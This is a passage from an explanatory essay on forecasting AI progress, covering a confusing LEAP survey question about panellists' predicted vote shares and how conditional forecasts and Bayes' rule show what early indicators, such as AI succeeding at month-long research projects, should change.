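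A question in LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, caused more serious confusion. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would, at that point, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report, published that November, presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

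Readers on an online forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another forecaster gives rapid progress only a 2% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 25% if it doesn't. The expected share is again about 26% (0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 25%). Both forecasters would give the same answer, even though the first thinks rapid progress is ten times as likely as the second does.

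The right answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises squared error, so the first forecaster should answer 26%. If LEAP penalised absolute error, the same forecaster should answer 10%, the share they expect in the more likely case.

Few respondents are likely to have worked this out during a long survey. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and METR (2026) considers difficulty with complex quantitative questions the most severe problem with surveys. By early December the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction made the description accurate, but readers still can't tell from it how many people answered the question as written.

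The institute defended its question about the panel by arguing that researchers can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. It also pointed out that this was one of many questions. Both points are fair, but also asking for the probability directly, as the critics suggested, would have taken little extra effort. The AGI question is better designed because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

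The same dispute showed that people can read one description very differently. A critic put the chance of reaching even the slow scenario by 2030 well below one in a thousand, while one of the report's authors said some people thought AI had already reached it. The 2030 vote will therefore depend on how panellists read the scenarios as well as on what AI can do. The panellists who vote also have their own forecasts to defend, and the panel's membership may change before then.

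### What an early indicator should change

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest that forecasters could also judge which questions would be most informative. Similarly, forecasters can make conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely a distant event would be if some nearer event happened. People can check whether the nearer event happens, even if they cannot observe the distant one.

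In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI would do well on various research tasks by 2027.

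| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The month-long projects would shrink the gap between the medians from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. Bayes' rule shows what such a change requires. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 8% chance of threefold acceleration. If it is coming, the forecaster gives AI a 68% chance of succeeding at the projects by 2027, and otherwise a 27% chance. After AI succeeds, the probability of acceleration should be

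(0.08 × 0.68) ÷ (0.08 × 0.68 + 0.92 × 0.27) = 18%

The values 68% and 27% are invented to reproduce the superforecasters' medians. The important figure is their ratio, about 2.5, which measures how strongly success favours acceleration. If AI fails, the same forecaster should lower the probability of acceleration to about 4%. A forecaster who would raise the probability after a success but not lower it after a failure is making a mistake.

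Most of the pilot's participants thought they would learn little if AI beat people on RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems take about a day, because many already expected this by 2027. If a forecaster puts the probability of acceleration at 8%, and gives AI a 95% chance of success with acceleration and 90% without it, success raises the probability of acceleration only to 8.4%. Failure would lower it to about 4%. A benchmark that everyone expects AI to pass is therefore informative mainly if AI fails it.

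Measurement error makes indicators less informative. Suppose an evaluation of the month-long projects recognises 90% of real successes but also passes 20% of the models that can't do the work. A pass should then raise the forecaster's probability from 8% to only 13%. A planner who treated the pass as proof of success would overreact by raising it to 18%.

METR calls the pilot's figures only suggestive, because few people took part and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The experts' median barely changed, but individual experts may have moved in opposite directions. Forecasters who agreed about acceleration could still disagree about its consequences. Superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, a chance below 0.5%, while the experts' medians were all above 18%. Assuming a tenfold acceleration did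 not close this gap.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who want to know the effect of a policy. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate. Forecasters might expect more deaths if a government imposes one, because governments are more likely to do so when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues therefore asked forecasters to imagine that each policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. An early indicator, though, can be useful without causing the threshold to be crossed, as long as it is more likely when the threshold is near.

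At the end of 2027, researchers can score forecasts of whether AI succeeded at the month-long projects if someone has run a suitable evaluation. They still won't know whether success is 2.5 times as likely when acceleration is coming. To estimate that ratio from experience, they would need many similar indicators and thresholds whose outcomes are known.
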